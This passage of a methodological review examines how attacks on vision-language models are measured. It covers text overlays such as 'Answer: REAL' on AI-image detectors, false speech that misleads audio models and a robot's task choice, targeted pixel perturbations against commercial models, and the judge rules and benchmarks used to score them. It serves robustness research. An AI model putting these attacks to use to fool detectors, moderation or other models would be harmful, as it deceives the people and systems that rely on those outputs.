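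The mask removes part of the picture but adds no letters or shapes for the model to interpret. A model might change its answer in response to any prominent word, regardless of its meaning. This is a particular concern when there are few classes. The researchers found that attacks worked better on age, gender and smiling than on aircraft and countries, and suggested that web images often pair text with descriptions of people. But gender and smiling have two classes each and age has four, while the aircraft and country datasets normally have far more. A random error is therefore more likely to match the target class in the tests about people.

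### Words and speech that do not name an answer

*Typographic Attack Against VLM-Based AI-Generated Image Detection* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) compared the effects of misleading and random text on models that had to decide whether an image was a real photograph or AI-generated. The attack added an instruction such as "Answer: REAL" to a fake image, or the opposite instruction to a real one. The control added two unrelated words, such as "piano basket". Both examples have 12 characters, and the font size and position were the same, so the two overlays should cover about the same amount of the picture.

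Their success rates are conditional ASRs. The table shows the results as percentages for Ivy-Fake, a set of 1,250 real and 1,250 fake images. For models that can either answer directly or reason first, it shows the results for direct answers.

| Model | Clean accuracy, real | Clean accuracy, fake | Real to fake, random words | Real to fake, instruction | Fake to real, random words | Fake to real, instruction |
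|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivy-xDetector | 85.7 | 80.9 | 0.2 | 23.9 | 21.5 | 77.5 |
| Veritas++ | 99.3 | 40.4 | 1.8 | 26.4 | 25.4 | 78.6 |
| BusterX++ | 93.9 | 41.9 | 9.2 | 54.8 | 17.6 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3.8-24B | 93.0 | 51.5 | 15.8 | 35.3 | 4.7 | 49.5 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 93.4 | 39.4 | 15.8 | 93.0 | 2.4 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.2 | 48.7 | 6.7 | 32.5 | 3.9 | 57.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.9 | 41.8 | 8.9 | 35.4 | 6.9 | 40.2 |

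The instruction had a larger effect than random words in every row and in both directions. The same was true for the reasoning modes and on a second dataset, GenImage, making 40 comparisons in all. This is strong evidence that the meaning of the text matters. But random words also changed up to a quarter of correct answers, and without this control, researchers would have attributed all of those changes to the attack.

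The logo attacks, which Lee and colleagues adapted from the web artifact study, show why a random-word control matters. With BusterX++ in direct mode, a logo for Google's Gemini turned 9.8% of correct "real" verdicts into "fake". Random words did the same to 9.2%, and without that comparison the logo could pass for a weak but genuine attack. With GLM-4.6V-Flash, the logo changed only 3.5% of verdicts, while random words changed 15.8%. The comparison is looser for logos because a logo differs from two words in shape and area. It is also looser for the file paths that the researchers tested and for the single word "REAL", which is shorter than the random text.

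Random words also help explain why models seem more vulnerable when they reason before answering. The attack's success rate was higher with reasoning than without it in 42 of 48 same-model comparisons. For Qwen3.8 on Ivy-Fake's real images, reasoning raised the error rate with random words from 15.8% to 24.6%, so the model became somewhat less stable in general. But it raised the instruction's success rate much more, from 35.3% to 91.8%, which suggests that reasoning made the model rely more on the content of the text.

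Chen and Ghadiyaram ran a similar control with sound. On WorldSense, random noise and random speech left the target rate close to its clean level. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the rates were 16.0% with noise and 17.1% with random speech. The 23.2% reported earlier for a voice that named only the option's letter is about six points above the rate for random speech. A short sentence that GPT-4o-mini wrote to suggest the target raised the rate to 81.8%.

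A muted version of the attack is a useful control when testing speech that people might not notice. Chen and Ghadiyaram played false speech at several volumes, and also muted, on 1,385 WorldSense questions. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave the target answer 18.3% of the time with the speech muted and 21.9% at a volume of 0.05, so the voice added only 3.6 points, or 50 questions. In a separate test with 16 people, listeners failed to notice the voice in 77.3% of ratings at a volume of 0.05. At a volume of 2, when every listener noticed it, the target rate was 54.7%.

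Neutral speech can cause errors. In a test on 100 sound recordings, adding the spoken sentence "This is an audio recording" reduced Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy from 55% to between 48% and 51%, depending on its position in the clip. A sentence that named the wrong sound reduced accuracy to 23%. Most of that drop therefore came from the false message, though the two sentences also differed in length and wording.

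In another experiment, the same model chose one of ten tasks for a robot, based on camera images and a spoken instruction. It chose correctly in 180 of 200 trials and never chose the attacker's task. Adding "The lights are on" to the audio did not change these totals. When the added speech named a different task, the model chose that task in 50 trials and the right one in 150. The target rate rose by 25 percentage points, while accuracy fell by only 15, because up to 20 of the 50 successes came from trials that the model was already getting wrong. When matching text was also added to the camera image, the model chose the attacker's task in 140 trials.

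### When a model leans towards one answer

In a test with two possible answers, a model's bias towards one answer makes attacks towards that answer look more successful. Most of the models in the table above favour "real". They recognize nearly all the real photographs but miss about half or more of the fake images, and they already give those missed images the answer that a fake-to-real attacker wants.

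GLM-4.6V-Flash is the most extreme case. On GenImage, it correctly identified only 95 of 1,000 fake images and 851 of 909 real ones when it answered directly. The instruction then changed 46 of the 95 correct "fake" verdicts and 799 of the 851 correct "real" verdicts. If its other answers stayed the same, the different measures give:

| Direction | Raw ASR | Conditional ASR | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
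| Real to fake | 94% | 94% | 88 points |
| Fake to real | 95% | 48% | 5 points |

The two attacks have about the same raw ASR, but 905 of the 951 fake-to-real "successes" were already errors on the clean images. Conditional ASR excludes these errors and is 48%, so the attack was much weaker in that direction. That figure is based on only 95 images and has a standard error of about five points.

Conditional ASR does not remove every effect of a model's lean toward one answer. Suppose a model calls an image fake only when the evidence is very strong. Many of the fake images it catches will barely pass that threshold, so even a harmless change could switch its answer to "real". Most real photographs will be far below the threshold, so the same change will rarely affect the answer. Measuring how much of the difference in ASR between the two directions comes from the threshold therefore requires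 a neutral control in each direction.

Lee and colleagues' results for Ivy-xDetector, a model built to detect AI-generated images, show a strong shift towards one answer. They tested images it had classified correctly, and also added text to 50 real and 50 fake images it had classified wrongly. They originally wanted to see whether true labels could correct the errors, but they also tested random words.

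| Image | Verdict without text | Verdicts that random words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fake | Fake (correct) | 21.5% |
| Real | Fake (wrong) | 74.0% |
| Real | Real (correct) | 0.2% |
| Fake | Real (wrong) | 2.0% |

Random words often changed "fake" to "real" and hardly ever changed "real" to "fake", whether or not the original verdict was correct. Some of the 74% probably reflects borderline images, because a model is more likely to be unsure about images it gets wrong. Still, text with no relevant meaning clearly moved this model towards "real".

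This shift accounts for part of the apparent strength of the fake-to-real instruction. On Ivy-Fake, the instruction succeeded against Ivy-xDetector 77.5% of the time in that direction and 23.9% in the other, a gap of 54 points. Subtracting the success rates for random words leaves 56 and 24 points, a gap of 32. The instruction does work better in the fake-to-real direction, but about 40% of the original difference also appears with random words.

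A model's bias towards "real" or "fake" on clean images does not reliably predict which way random text will push it. Qwen3.8, GLM-4.6V-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 all lean towards "real", yet random words turned more of their correct "real" verdicts into "fake" than correct "fake" verdicts into "real". This may be because these models treat pasted text as a sign that someone has edited the picture. A tester therefore has to measure the neutral control's effect in both directions instead of inferring it from clean accuracy.

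Combining the two directions would hide all of this. In the Ivy-Fake table, the instruction succeeds against GLM-4.6V-Flash on 93.0% of the real images that the model classified correctly and 13.0% of the fake ones. Pooling these images gives 69%, mainly because 70% of them are real. If the model leaned less towards "real", the pooled rate would fall even if the success rate in each direction stayed the same.

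The results for correct instructions are further evidence that meaning matters. Lee and colleagues wrote the correct instruction on images that Ivy-xDetector had misclassified. On fake images it had called real, the instruction corrected 48% of the errors, compared with 2% for random words. On real images it had called fake, the instruction corrected all 50 errors, but random words alone corrected 37. Reporting only the average recovery of 74% would therefore credit the instruction with many corrections that random words also produced.

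Chen and Ghadiyaram found a similar shift in content moderation, where Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had to label videos as harmful or harmless. Without an attack, it labelled 73.8% of the harmful videos harmless. Adding a voice that claimed the video was safe raised this to 92.0%. Most of these errors therefore reflect the model's existing bias, although the attack still removed a net 69% of the correct "harmful" labels. In a follow-up, the same speech also made the model less likely to label harmless videos as harmful. This indicates a general shift towards "harmless", which could easily be mistaken for a specific failure to recognize harmful content if only harmful videos were tested.

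## Pixel perturbations and the scoring of free-form answers

A pixel perturbation adds no readable text to the image, so the model's reply is the only evidence of what the attack did. When that reply is free text, the tester has to choose a rule for what counts as a successful attack. The rules in use differ so much that the same replies can give a success rate of 55% under one rule and less than 1% under another.

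### When the question is about something else

In *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023) attacked the image encoder, the part of a vision-language model that turns a picture into numbers for the language model. They aimed to stop the encoder from matching a photograph to its correct label or caption, without using the questions that the full model would later answer. Their "normal" setting lets each pixel value change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, and their "strong" setting allows changes of up to 51, which are plainly visible.

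The table shows the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 and its encoder under one of the three attacks, in percent.

| Task | Clean | Normal | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone, labelling the main object | 89.21 | 30.01 | 0.15 |
| LLaVA, naming the main object | 87.51 | 52.06 | 8.11 |
| LLaVA, VQAv2 questions | 78.43 | 67.41 | 44.60 |
| LLaVA, questions about text (TextVQA) | 62.14 | 54.23 | 42.88 |
| LLaVA, yes/no questions about objects (POPE) | 85.55 | 73.80 | 65.00 |
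| LLaVA, science questions (ScienceQA) | 71.59 | 69.81 | 68.22 |

The encoder's accuracy fell to almost zero, while LLaVA still answered 44.60% of the VQAv2 questions correctly. Most of this apparent resilience comes from the questions, because they were a different task from the encoder's, rather than from the language model making up for the damage. When Cui and colleagues asked LLaVA for the main object, which the attack targeted, its accuracy fell to 8.11%. These low accuracies were measured with visible perturbations. At normal strength, LLaVA lost only 11 points on VQAv2.

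An encoder that mislabels a picture may still retain its content. Another of the attacks reduced the encoder's accuracy to 0.04% with imperceptible changes, but LLaVA still named the main object correctly 77.10% of the time.

Cui and colleagues broke down LLaVA's drop in accuracy on VQAv2 by question type. The drop was largest for questions such as "what animal" and "what color", and smallest for those that begin with "is", "has" or "can". They conclude that an attack does less harm when the question is about something other than the attacked object. In one of their examples, LLaVA could still tell whether an attacked photograph was taken at sunset but got the colour of the plane wrong.

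However, questions that begin with "is", "has" or "can" are mostly yes/no questions, and a model that can no longer use the image still gets about half of those right by guessing. On POPE, whose yes/no questions are directly about objects, the strong version of the same attack reduced the accuracy of another model, InstructBLIP, from 82.83% to 52.00%. That is a relative drop of 37%, or 94% after correcting for guessing. To separate the effect of a question's subject from the effect of its format, a tester would have to compare open-ended questions about the attacked object with open-ended questions about the rest of the scene.

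Cui and colleagues themselves give a simpler explanation for the ScienceQA result, which is that the text of the question is often enough to find the answer.

In another experiment, Cui and colleagues added a one-sentence description of the correct object to the prompt and asked for the main object again. Under the strong attack, the description raised BLIP-2's accuracy from 2.37% to 98.43%, slightly above the 97.67% it scored on clean images with the same help. They suspect that the model ignored the image and took its answer from the description. If so, the study's highest accuracy under attack came from a test that hardly depended on the image.

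They also replaced the free question about the main object with 20 yes/no questions, one for each of 20 possible classes, and took the class with the most confident "yes". This is close to asking about the same attacked images in two formats, although each yes/no question also included a description of its object. On ImageNet pictures attacked at normal strength, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 28.10% to 11.46% with free answers and from 90.62% to 57.26% with the fixed classes. The fixed classes had the larger drop in percentage points (33 against 17), but free answers had the larger relative drop (59% against 37%), so which format looks more vulnerable depends on the measure.

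### From a description to a success rate

Most newer pixel attacks on commercial models are targeted. The attacker takes a source picture and an unrelated target picture, then perturbs the source so that a model will describe it as if it were the target. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested several such attacks on 1,000 pairs of pictures, with changes of up to 16 in each pixel value. They scored the replies with a procedure they took from an earlier attack, M-Attack:

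1. Give the model the attacked picture with the prompt "Describe this image."
2. Have the same model describe the target picture.
3. Ask GPT-4o to rate how similar the two descriptions are, from 0 to 1.
4. Count a success if the rating is above a threshold.

The threshold in their main results is 0.5, but they also report results at 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of M-Attack and its successor, M-Attack-V2. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had tested M-Attack-V2 on GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*.

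| Model and attack | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, M-Attack | 55.4 | 23.4 | 10.4 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.4, M-Attack-V2 | 71.6 | 37.9 | 21.8 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, M-Attack | 80.5 | 49.2 | 29.1 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, M-Attack-V2 | 92.2 | 64.5 | 45.4 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, M-Attack | 67.2 | 26.8 | 13.8 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, M-Attack-V2 | 84.1 | 47.5 | 28.1 | 2.3 |

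Within each row the replies and the ratings are the same, and only the cut-off moves. The size of an improvement depends on it too. On GPT-5.4, M-Attack-V2 succeeds 1.3 times as often as M-Attack at the lowest threshold and five times as often at the highest. (Yuan and colleagues switched off one component of the released M-Attack-V2 to keep the comparison with their own attack fair, so these rates may understate it.)

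The judge's instructions assign ratings from 0.3 to 0.5 to descriptions that are "related but not highly similar", and ratings from 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions of the same subject with a different perspective or missing details. A threshold of 0.3 therefore counts as successes replies that, on this scale, do not share the target's subject. A threshold of 0.9 requires the attacked picture to produce nearly the same description as the target, which is more than most attackers would need. For testing whether the model reported the wrong subject, 0.5 is the most sensible of the four thresholds.

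Studies use different thresholds for success, though. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) also uses 0.5, while *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) uses 0.3. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) includes results for M-Attack against GPT-4o at stricter thresholds, with success rates of 22.4% at 0.8 and 6.4% at 0.9. M-Attack's developers had reported a success rate of over 90% against that model.

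Attacks that score far apart keep the same order at every threshold, but some that score close together do not, although Yuan and colleagues write that the order never changes. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, their own attack beats M-Attack-V2 by 67.4% to 65.9% at a threshold of 0.5 and loses by 45.5% to 48.6% at 0.7.

Two studies may not be comparable even if they use the same threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, Yuan and colleagues report that M-Attack succeeds on 77.0% of pairs against Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* tests M-Attack on a model of the same name, with the same threshold and pixel budget, and reports no success measure above 11%. The latter uses only 100 pairs, but chance cannot explain a gap this large. Differences in the open models used to compute the perturbations, the image resizing, the prompts or the exact model version could each have contributed.

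The reference description also differs between models within a study, because each model under attack is measured against its own description of the target picture. A model that writes long, specific descriptions may get lower ratings than one that writes short, general ones, even if both have mistaken the picture for the target.

### The missing clean baseline

The clean target rate here is how often the clean source picture already passes the test. It should be close to zero when the pictures are unrelated, but the published tables don't report it. Yuan and colleagues tested four older attacks on the first 100 pairs, and because these attacks almost never work on current models, their success rates are a rough substitute. At a threshold of 0.5, none succeeded more than 1% of the time against any of the six commercial models.

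One open model, Gemma-3-27B, behaved very differently. At a threshold of 0.3 the four older attacks "succeeded" against it on 54% to 68% of pairs, compared with at most 11% on the other 11 models. M-Attack reached 72.0%. If the average of the older attacks, 61%, stands in for the clean target rate, the correction used earlier for targeted attacks reduces M-Attack's rate to

(72 − 61)/(100 − 61) = 28%.

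This estimate is rough, since the older attacks may have had some real effect and used fewer pairs. But most of the 72% is probably not due to M-Attack.

Between 4% and 10% of the pairs under the older attacks scored above 0.9, which means that Gemma described two unrelated pictures in nearly the same way. It may sometimes have given a stock reply to both, such as a request to upload an image. The tester could check this by reading a few dozen replies. Including a row for clean images would have exposed the problem whatever its cause.

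### Counting keywords

Keyword matching replaces the similarity rating with a search for particular words. In Yuan and colleagues' version, GPT-4o picks up to three nouns for the main subjects of the target description, and the tester counts how often those nouns or their synonyms appear in the description of the attacked picture. The rule can require any one of the keywords, a majority, or all of them.

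Under these three rules, the rates for M-Attack-V2 are 72%, 54% and 11% on GPT-5.4, and 86%, 72% and 22% on Claude Opus 4.6. Requiring any keyword gives about the same result as a similarity threshold of 0.3, and requiring all of them is much stricter than a threshold of 0.7.

The keyword rates, which Yuan and colleagues present as a check that does not rely on judgement, still rely on it in part because GPT-4o also chooses the keywords. A poor choice changes the rate. For example, if the target picture shows a man with an umbrella on a beach, the keyword "man" will match very many descriptions. Like the looser kind of string matching, the rule also counts passing mentions as matches.

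### A changed reply is not a delivered message

The targeted success rate measures how often a model describes the attacker's target. When the rate is low, the model may still be describing the source picture incorrectly, because an attack can change the reply without producing the target. A vague or confused description is useless to an attacker who wants the model to repeat a particular web address, but it still misleads anyone who relies on it. Testers therefore need to measure both how often the attack makes the reply wrong and how often it produces the content the attacker intended.

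In Yuan and colleagues' test of defences, slightly blurring the attacked pictures reduced their own attack's success rate from 82% to 29% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 43% to 3% on GPT-5.4. The success rate counts only replies that match the target, so it doesn't measure how many of the others accurately described the source. This matters because a defence that restores the right answer is worth much more than one that turns a false description into a useless one.

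*One Attack to Fool Them All* judges attacks on descriptions by how similar the output is to the target. For VQAv2 questions, it instead reports the remaining accuracy and the share of exact matches, where lower values indicate a stronger attack. Exact matching rejects many correct replies even on clean VQAv2 images, so a low score under attack is hard to interpret without the clean score.

### Replies that name both objects

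The similarity and keyword rules accept a reply that names both the target and the original object. Yuan and colleagues explicitly instruct their judge to give a high score when one text contains extra information that does not contradict the other. *Omni-Attack*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, uses a stricter rule. Its judge, GPT-4.1, classifies the model's description of an attacked picture as fitting the true category, the target category, both, or neither. The attack counts as a success only if the description fits the target category alone.

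The paper's supplement includes a picture of a memorial plaque that the attack was meant to make the model identify as a freight car. The model described a freight car with graffiti next to an information panel about a church. The table compares a shortened version of that reply with three invented ones.

| Reply | Description spoiled | Target keyword present | Target named alone |
|---|---|---|---|
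| A plaque about a church | No | No | No |
| A rusty metal door | Yes | No | No |
| A freight car beside a panel about a church | Partly | Yes | No |
| A freight car with graffiti | Yes | Yes | Yes |

According to the supplement, earlier attacks scored "substantially lower" under this rule than in their original papers, but it gives no figures, so the effect of the rule itself remains unknown. Comparing new scores with old ones would not isolate that effect, because the prompt also differs. *Omni-Attack* asks for a detailed description of up to five sentences, which gives a model more room to mention both objects than a short caption would. A tester could measure the rule's effect by scoring the same set of descriptions both ways.

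An online summary of the paper, Papernotes' *Omni-Attack* (2026), justifies the stricter rule on the grounds that if a reply may contain both objects, the tester can mistake a model's ordinary hallucination for a successful attack. That concern is fair in general, but hallucination explains little of the success that Yuan and colleagues report, because it would also have helped the four older attacks, which almost never passed the 0.5 threshold on commercial models. A model describing a plaque is also very unlikely to mention a freight car by coincidence.

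The better argument for the strict rule is that it measures whether an attack replaces the original object in the description. If a content filter has to notice a weapon in a picture, an attack that adds a freight car to the description but leaves the weapon in it has failed. The keyword rule is a better fit when a model counts the vehicles in a street, because an added freight car is already a harmful error there. A paper would therefore do best to publish all four of the judge's categories and let readers combine them. In RIO-Bench's open-ended score, a reply that names both objects gets zero because the two cancel.

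### What "open-ended" means in *Omni-Attack*

The full title of *Omni-Attack* refers to "open-ended VQA", but nearly all the visual examples in its supplement list answer options. One asks how many giraffes are in a photo and offers zero, one, two and four. Another asks which emotion a picture shows.

The term seems to refer to the variety of the questions and to models that produce text instead of a class label. It does not mean that the model sees no options. The paper's benchmark, AdvRobustBench, has 1,000 items adapted from existing tests, and Papernotes describes its visual questions, which come from the general test MMBench, as multiple-choice. The other main part comes from OCRBench-v2, a test of reading text in images, and appears to be open-ended in the usual sense. For those items, the supplement has a language model invent a plausible wrong answer from the question and the right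 answer, with no list involved, and has another prompt compare the model's output with a reference text. (One of the printed examples does ask for the text in an image with four options, but it may come from MMBench, which also has questions about text.)

The conditional attack success rate (ASR) counts an attacked reply as a success only if it gives the chosen wrong answer. The table shows the results by split, in percent, as Papernotes lists them. The first column includes the maximum change in each pixel value.

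| Split and change | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL 30B | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench, up to 8 | 71.8 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 65.8 | 15.5 | 13.9 |
| MMBench, up to 16 | 80.1 | 76.1 | 77.5 | 75.2 | 46.8 | 44.7 |
| OCRBench-v2, up to 8 | 25.2 | 24.6 | 25.3 | 22.8 | 4.6 | 4.3 |

The supplement reports success rates on OCRBench-v2 of 38.5% for GPT-4o and 19.5% for Claude 3.5 with the larger change. The commercial models in the table are at least a generation older than those in Yuan and colleagues' main tests.

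The attack succeeds about three times as often on the multiple-choice split as on the open-ended one, but the splits differ in task as well as format. The open-ended questions, from OCRBench-v2, require the attack to change what a model reads in a small area of text. Papernotes describes this as harder because the open models used to compute the perturbations are weak at text and because sharp black-on-white print leaves fewer pixels to alter. To isolate the effect of format, a tester could ask the same text questions as multiple choice, with the right answer, the attack's target answer and two other wrong answers as options.

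Guessing matters only in the multiple-choice split. With four options, an attack that only made the picture unreadable would still produce the attacker's answer about 25% of the time, while in free text it would almost never produce that exact answer. The rates of 66% to 72% for four of the models are far above 25%. The two Claude models' rates for the smaller change, 15.5% and 13.9%, are below it, so some or even most of those successes could result from confusion.

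*Omni-Attack* includes a control with random pixel changes, which almost never led GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 to the target answer. This rules out ordinary instability between runs as a major cause of the target answers. But random changes of this size leave the picture readable, so the control does not test whether the attack merely confuses the models. Counting how often the attacked models chose each of the other wrong options would test this, because models that were only confused would choose each one about as often as the target.

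Papernotes also lists much lower rates for earlier attacks on GPT-4.1, on the MMBench split with the smaller perturbation budget: 9.5% for AnyAttack, 6.9% for SSA-CWA, 3.4% for AttackVLM and 2.8% for M-Attack. The stricter judge can't explain these low rates, because multiple-choice items don't need one. M-Attack was built to make a model describe a different picture, but here it has to make the model give a particular wrong answer about a count, a relation or an emotion. The budget is also half the usual size for such attacks. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, halving the budget from 16 to 8 cut the average success rate of their attack from 60.0% to 28.3%.

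### How judge errors inflate low success rates

A program can match option letters with hardly any errors. A judge of free text makes some, and they distort low success rates the most. Let t be the true success rate, s the judge's sensitivity (the share of real successes it recognises) and f its false positive rate (the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes). The reported rate is

q = s·t + f(1 − t).

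Suppose a judge correctly labels 95% of successful attacks (s) and mislabels 5% of failed ones as successes (f), which would make it a good judge by most standards. If the attack really succeeds 2% of the time, 1,000 replies contain 20 successes and 980 failures. The judge counts 19 of the successes and 49 of the failures, so the measured success rate is 6.8%, and 72% of the counted successes are false. With the same judge, a true rate of 50% is measured as exactly 50%, and a true rate of 80% as 77%.

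Comparisons between weak attacks are also distorted. If one attack succeeds 2% of the time and another 4%, the reported rates are 6.8% and 8.6%, so the second attack looks only about a quarter more effective when it is actually twice as effective.

If the tester knows s and f, solving for t removes the error:

t = (q − f)/(s − f).

It is hard to measure f precisely enough. Suppose people check 100 replies that were not successes and find that the judge marked all of them correctly. A judge with a false positive rate of 3% would still pass that check about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). For a judge with a rate of 1% to pass as rarely, the check would have to cover about 300 replies. Few success rates below 5% that rely on a language model's judgement are backed by a check of that size, and the 3% to 9% that the older attacks mostly score at a threshold of 0.3 could consist largely of false positives.

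Judge errors can also create a conditional ASR where the attack does nothing. Take a judge that accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, with independent errors on the clean and attacked replies. If the model is right on 60% of questions in both cases, the judge accepts 59% of the clean replies. In 4.75% of all questions it accepts the clean reply and rejects the attacked one, although the model was equally right or wrong both times. The conditional ASR is 4.75/59, or 8.1%. At a clean accuracy of 90% it would be 5.5%. Multiple-choice questions with letter matching have almost none of this error, so it makes open-ended questions look more vulnerable, and more so when the model is weaker. (If the two replies are identical and the judge is consistent, its errors repeat and cancel out, so these figures are upper estimates.)

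Most comparisons of judge models with people use unattacked images. The GPT-4o judge that Zhang, Su and colleagues used for clean VQAv2 answers agreed closely with human markers, but it only had to decide whether an answer was right. Scoring a targeted attack requires recognising the target in a description, and the hard cases are replies that name both objects, name a related object, or mention the target only as a detail. The *Omni-Attack* supplement prints its judge prompts but no comparison with human ratings, and Yuan and colleagues check their judge against keywords instead of people. Agreement between two judge models would not show that either is accurate, because both may make the same mistakes.

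The tester can also check the judge with few human labels by running it on descriptions of the clean source pictures, where there is no attack to detect. Any "success" is then either a false positive or a chance resemblance between the two pictures, and a person only has to read those replies to tell which. The resulting rate is the baseline to subtract for that model and threshold.

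## How the robustness benchmarks compare

In most benchmarks of typographic attacks, models answer with an option letter, which avoids nearly all the judge errors that affect free-text answers. Results for the same model still differ widely. On clean images, LLaVA-1.5 answered 87% of questions correctly in one benchmark from 2024 and 51% in another. Much of the difference comes from the choice of wrong options. The benchmarks also report losses from attacks in different units.

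### Two benchmarks from 2024

Early typographic attacks pasted the name of a random wrong class onto a picture. *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (Qraitem, Tasnim et al., 2024) has a model choose the text instead. In one version, the model names the class most similar to the right one. In the other, GPT-4V suggests a wrong class along with a sentence that makes it sound plausible. The pictures come from five datasets with closely related classes, such as 196 car models or 37 pet breeds. The text goes in white strips above and below each picture, so it doesn't cover any of the image.

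Each question's options are the correct class and the wrong class that each attack in the study chose, so the list always includes the wrong class from the attack being tested as well as those from the other attacks. With six attacks, a question can have up to seven options, or fewer if some attacks chose the same class. Clean accuracy therefore depends on which attacks are in the study. Adding a seventh would put another plausible wrong answer on many of the lists and probably lower clean accuracy.

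The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five collections. The last column is for the attack with a sentence by GPT-4V.

| Model | No text | Random class | Class and sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 72.7 | 66.0 | 31.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 50.8 | 27.3 | 9.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 60.2 | 26.8 | 14.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 27.7 | 25.6 | 22.4 |

Qraitem and colleagues write that GPT-4V loses 41% of its performance under the strongest attack, while LLaVA and InstructBLIP lose 80%. These figures aren't comparable, because the 41% is a drop in percentage points and the 80% is a relative drop. GPT-4V and LLaVA both lose 40.9 points, which is 56% of GPT-4V's original performance and 81% of LLaVA's. GPT-4V's relative loss is therefore smaller, but the difference is less than the paper suggests.

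MiniGPT-4 lost the least accuracy, which the researchers attribute to its poor reading. It also had little accuracy to lose, since its clean score of 27.7% may not be far above chance (14% with seven options and 25% with four).

The Typographic Dataset, called Typo-D in the RIO-Bench experiments, covers more kinds of question. In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) drew on existing datasets for questions about objects, colours, counts and common sense. The dataset has two versions, with 1,570 and 20,000 images. The attack word is a random wrong answer of the same type as the correct one, such as another colour or number. For common-sense questions, it is one of the other options. Models answer with a letter. Later studies use the questions with two options, so the attack word is the only wrong answer.

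Cheng and colleagues first varied the size, opacity, colour and position of the text. LLaVA-1.5 answered 81.2% of the object questions correctly with the smallest text and 40.0% with the largest. They then built the dataset with settings that had lowered accuracy substantially, so the drops measured on it are near the high end for a single printed word.

On the smaller version, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 45.2%, and InstructBLIP's from 88.0% to 60.9%. A prompt asking the model to describe the image before answering, like the one in the RIO-Bench experiments, reduced LLaVA-1.5's drop from 42.1 to 13.9 percentage points.

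### Text that belongs in the scene

SceneTAP, by Cao and colleagues, aims to add false text that looks as if it belongs in the picture. A planning program chooses the words and a suitable place for them, and an image generator draws them in. Such text also misled models when it was printed and placed in real surroundings.

SceneTAP is unusual in covering both formats. Its ablation, which removes parts of the method one at a time, measures the attack success rate (ASR) on two-option colour questions from the Typographic Dataset and on open-ended questions from VQAv2. The open-ended questions have no list of options in which the attack word could appear. But comparing the two rates would not isolate the effect of the format, because the pictures and questions also differ between the two sets.

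*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,162 photographs of real attacks. Nine people photographed objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, for example a clock with a note that reads "taxi". The photographs cover 660 different objects and 206 attack words. Each photograph also has a clean version, in which the researchers painted over the writing in the colour of the note, and a synthetic version, in which they added the same word back in a computer font.

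Leaving the blank note in the clean picture is a good control because the note covers the same part of the scene in all three versions. However, SCAM has no random-word control.

Vision-language models choose between the object and the attack word, listed in random order, so the attack word is always the only wrong answer. The table shows the accuracy of five of the 12 models, in percent.

| Model | Clean | Photographed attack | Synthetic attack |
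|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 99.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 98.9 | 58.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 | 64.8 |

SCAM is easy to interpret because clean accuracy is so close to 100% that the accuracy drop, the relative drop and the conditional ASR are nearly the same. Its weakness is that a model guessing at random would choose the attack word half the time. Only accuracy clearly below 50%, such as the 39.5% of a LLaVA model built on Llama 3, proves on its own that the attack words pulled the model towards the wrong answer.

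Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that synthetic attacks are a reliable substitute for real ones. This is about right for the average scores of vision-language models. On average, the handwritten word misled a model on 325 of the 1,162 pictures and the synthetic word on 297. But both misled it on only 201, so the synthetic word failed on 38% of the pictures where the handwritten one worked. Some of that disagreement could be variation between runs. For 99 CLIP-style models, the synthetic words were clearly stronger, lowering scores by an average of 36 points, compared with 26 for the handwritten words.

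### Misleading scenes without added text

Chen and colleagues built MVI-Bench by pairing 624 misleading pictures with normal ones, in six categories: objects that resemble other objects, pictures of things mistaken for the things themselves, confusing materials, mirrors, partly hidden objects, and illusions. MVI-Bench contains no attack words, but each question's four options always include the answer that the misleading scene suggests, just as SCAM's options include the attack word.

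The benchmark's own metric is

MVI-Sensitivity = |Accₙ − Accₘ| / Accₙ,

where Accₙ is accuracy on the normal pictures and Accₘ is accuracy on the misleading ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 86.54% of the mirror questions correctly with normal pictures and 54.81% with misleading ones. Its sensitivity is (86.54 − 54.81)/86.54 = 31.73/86.54, or 36.7%.

This formula is the absolute value of the relative drop. If a model did better on the misleading pictures, its sensitivity would still be positive, as though the pictures had harmed it. This doesn't affect the published results, because no model in them improved.

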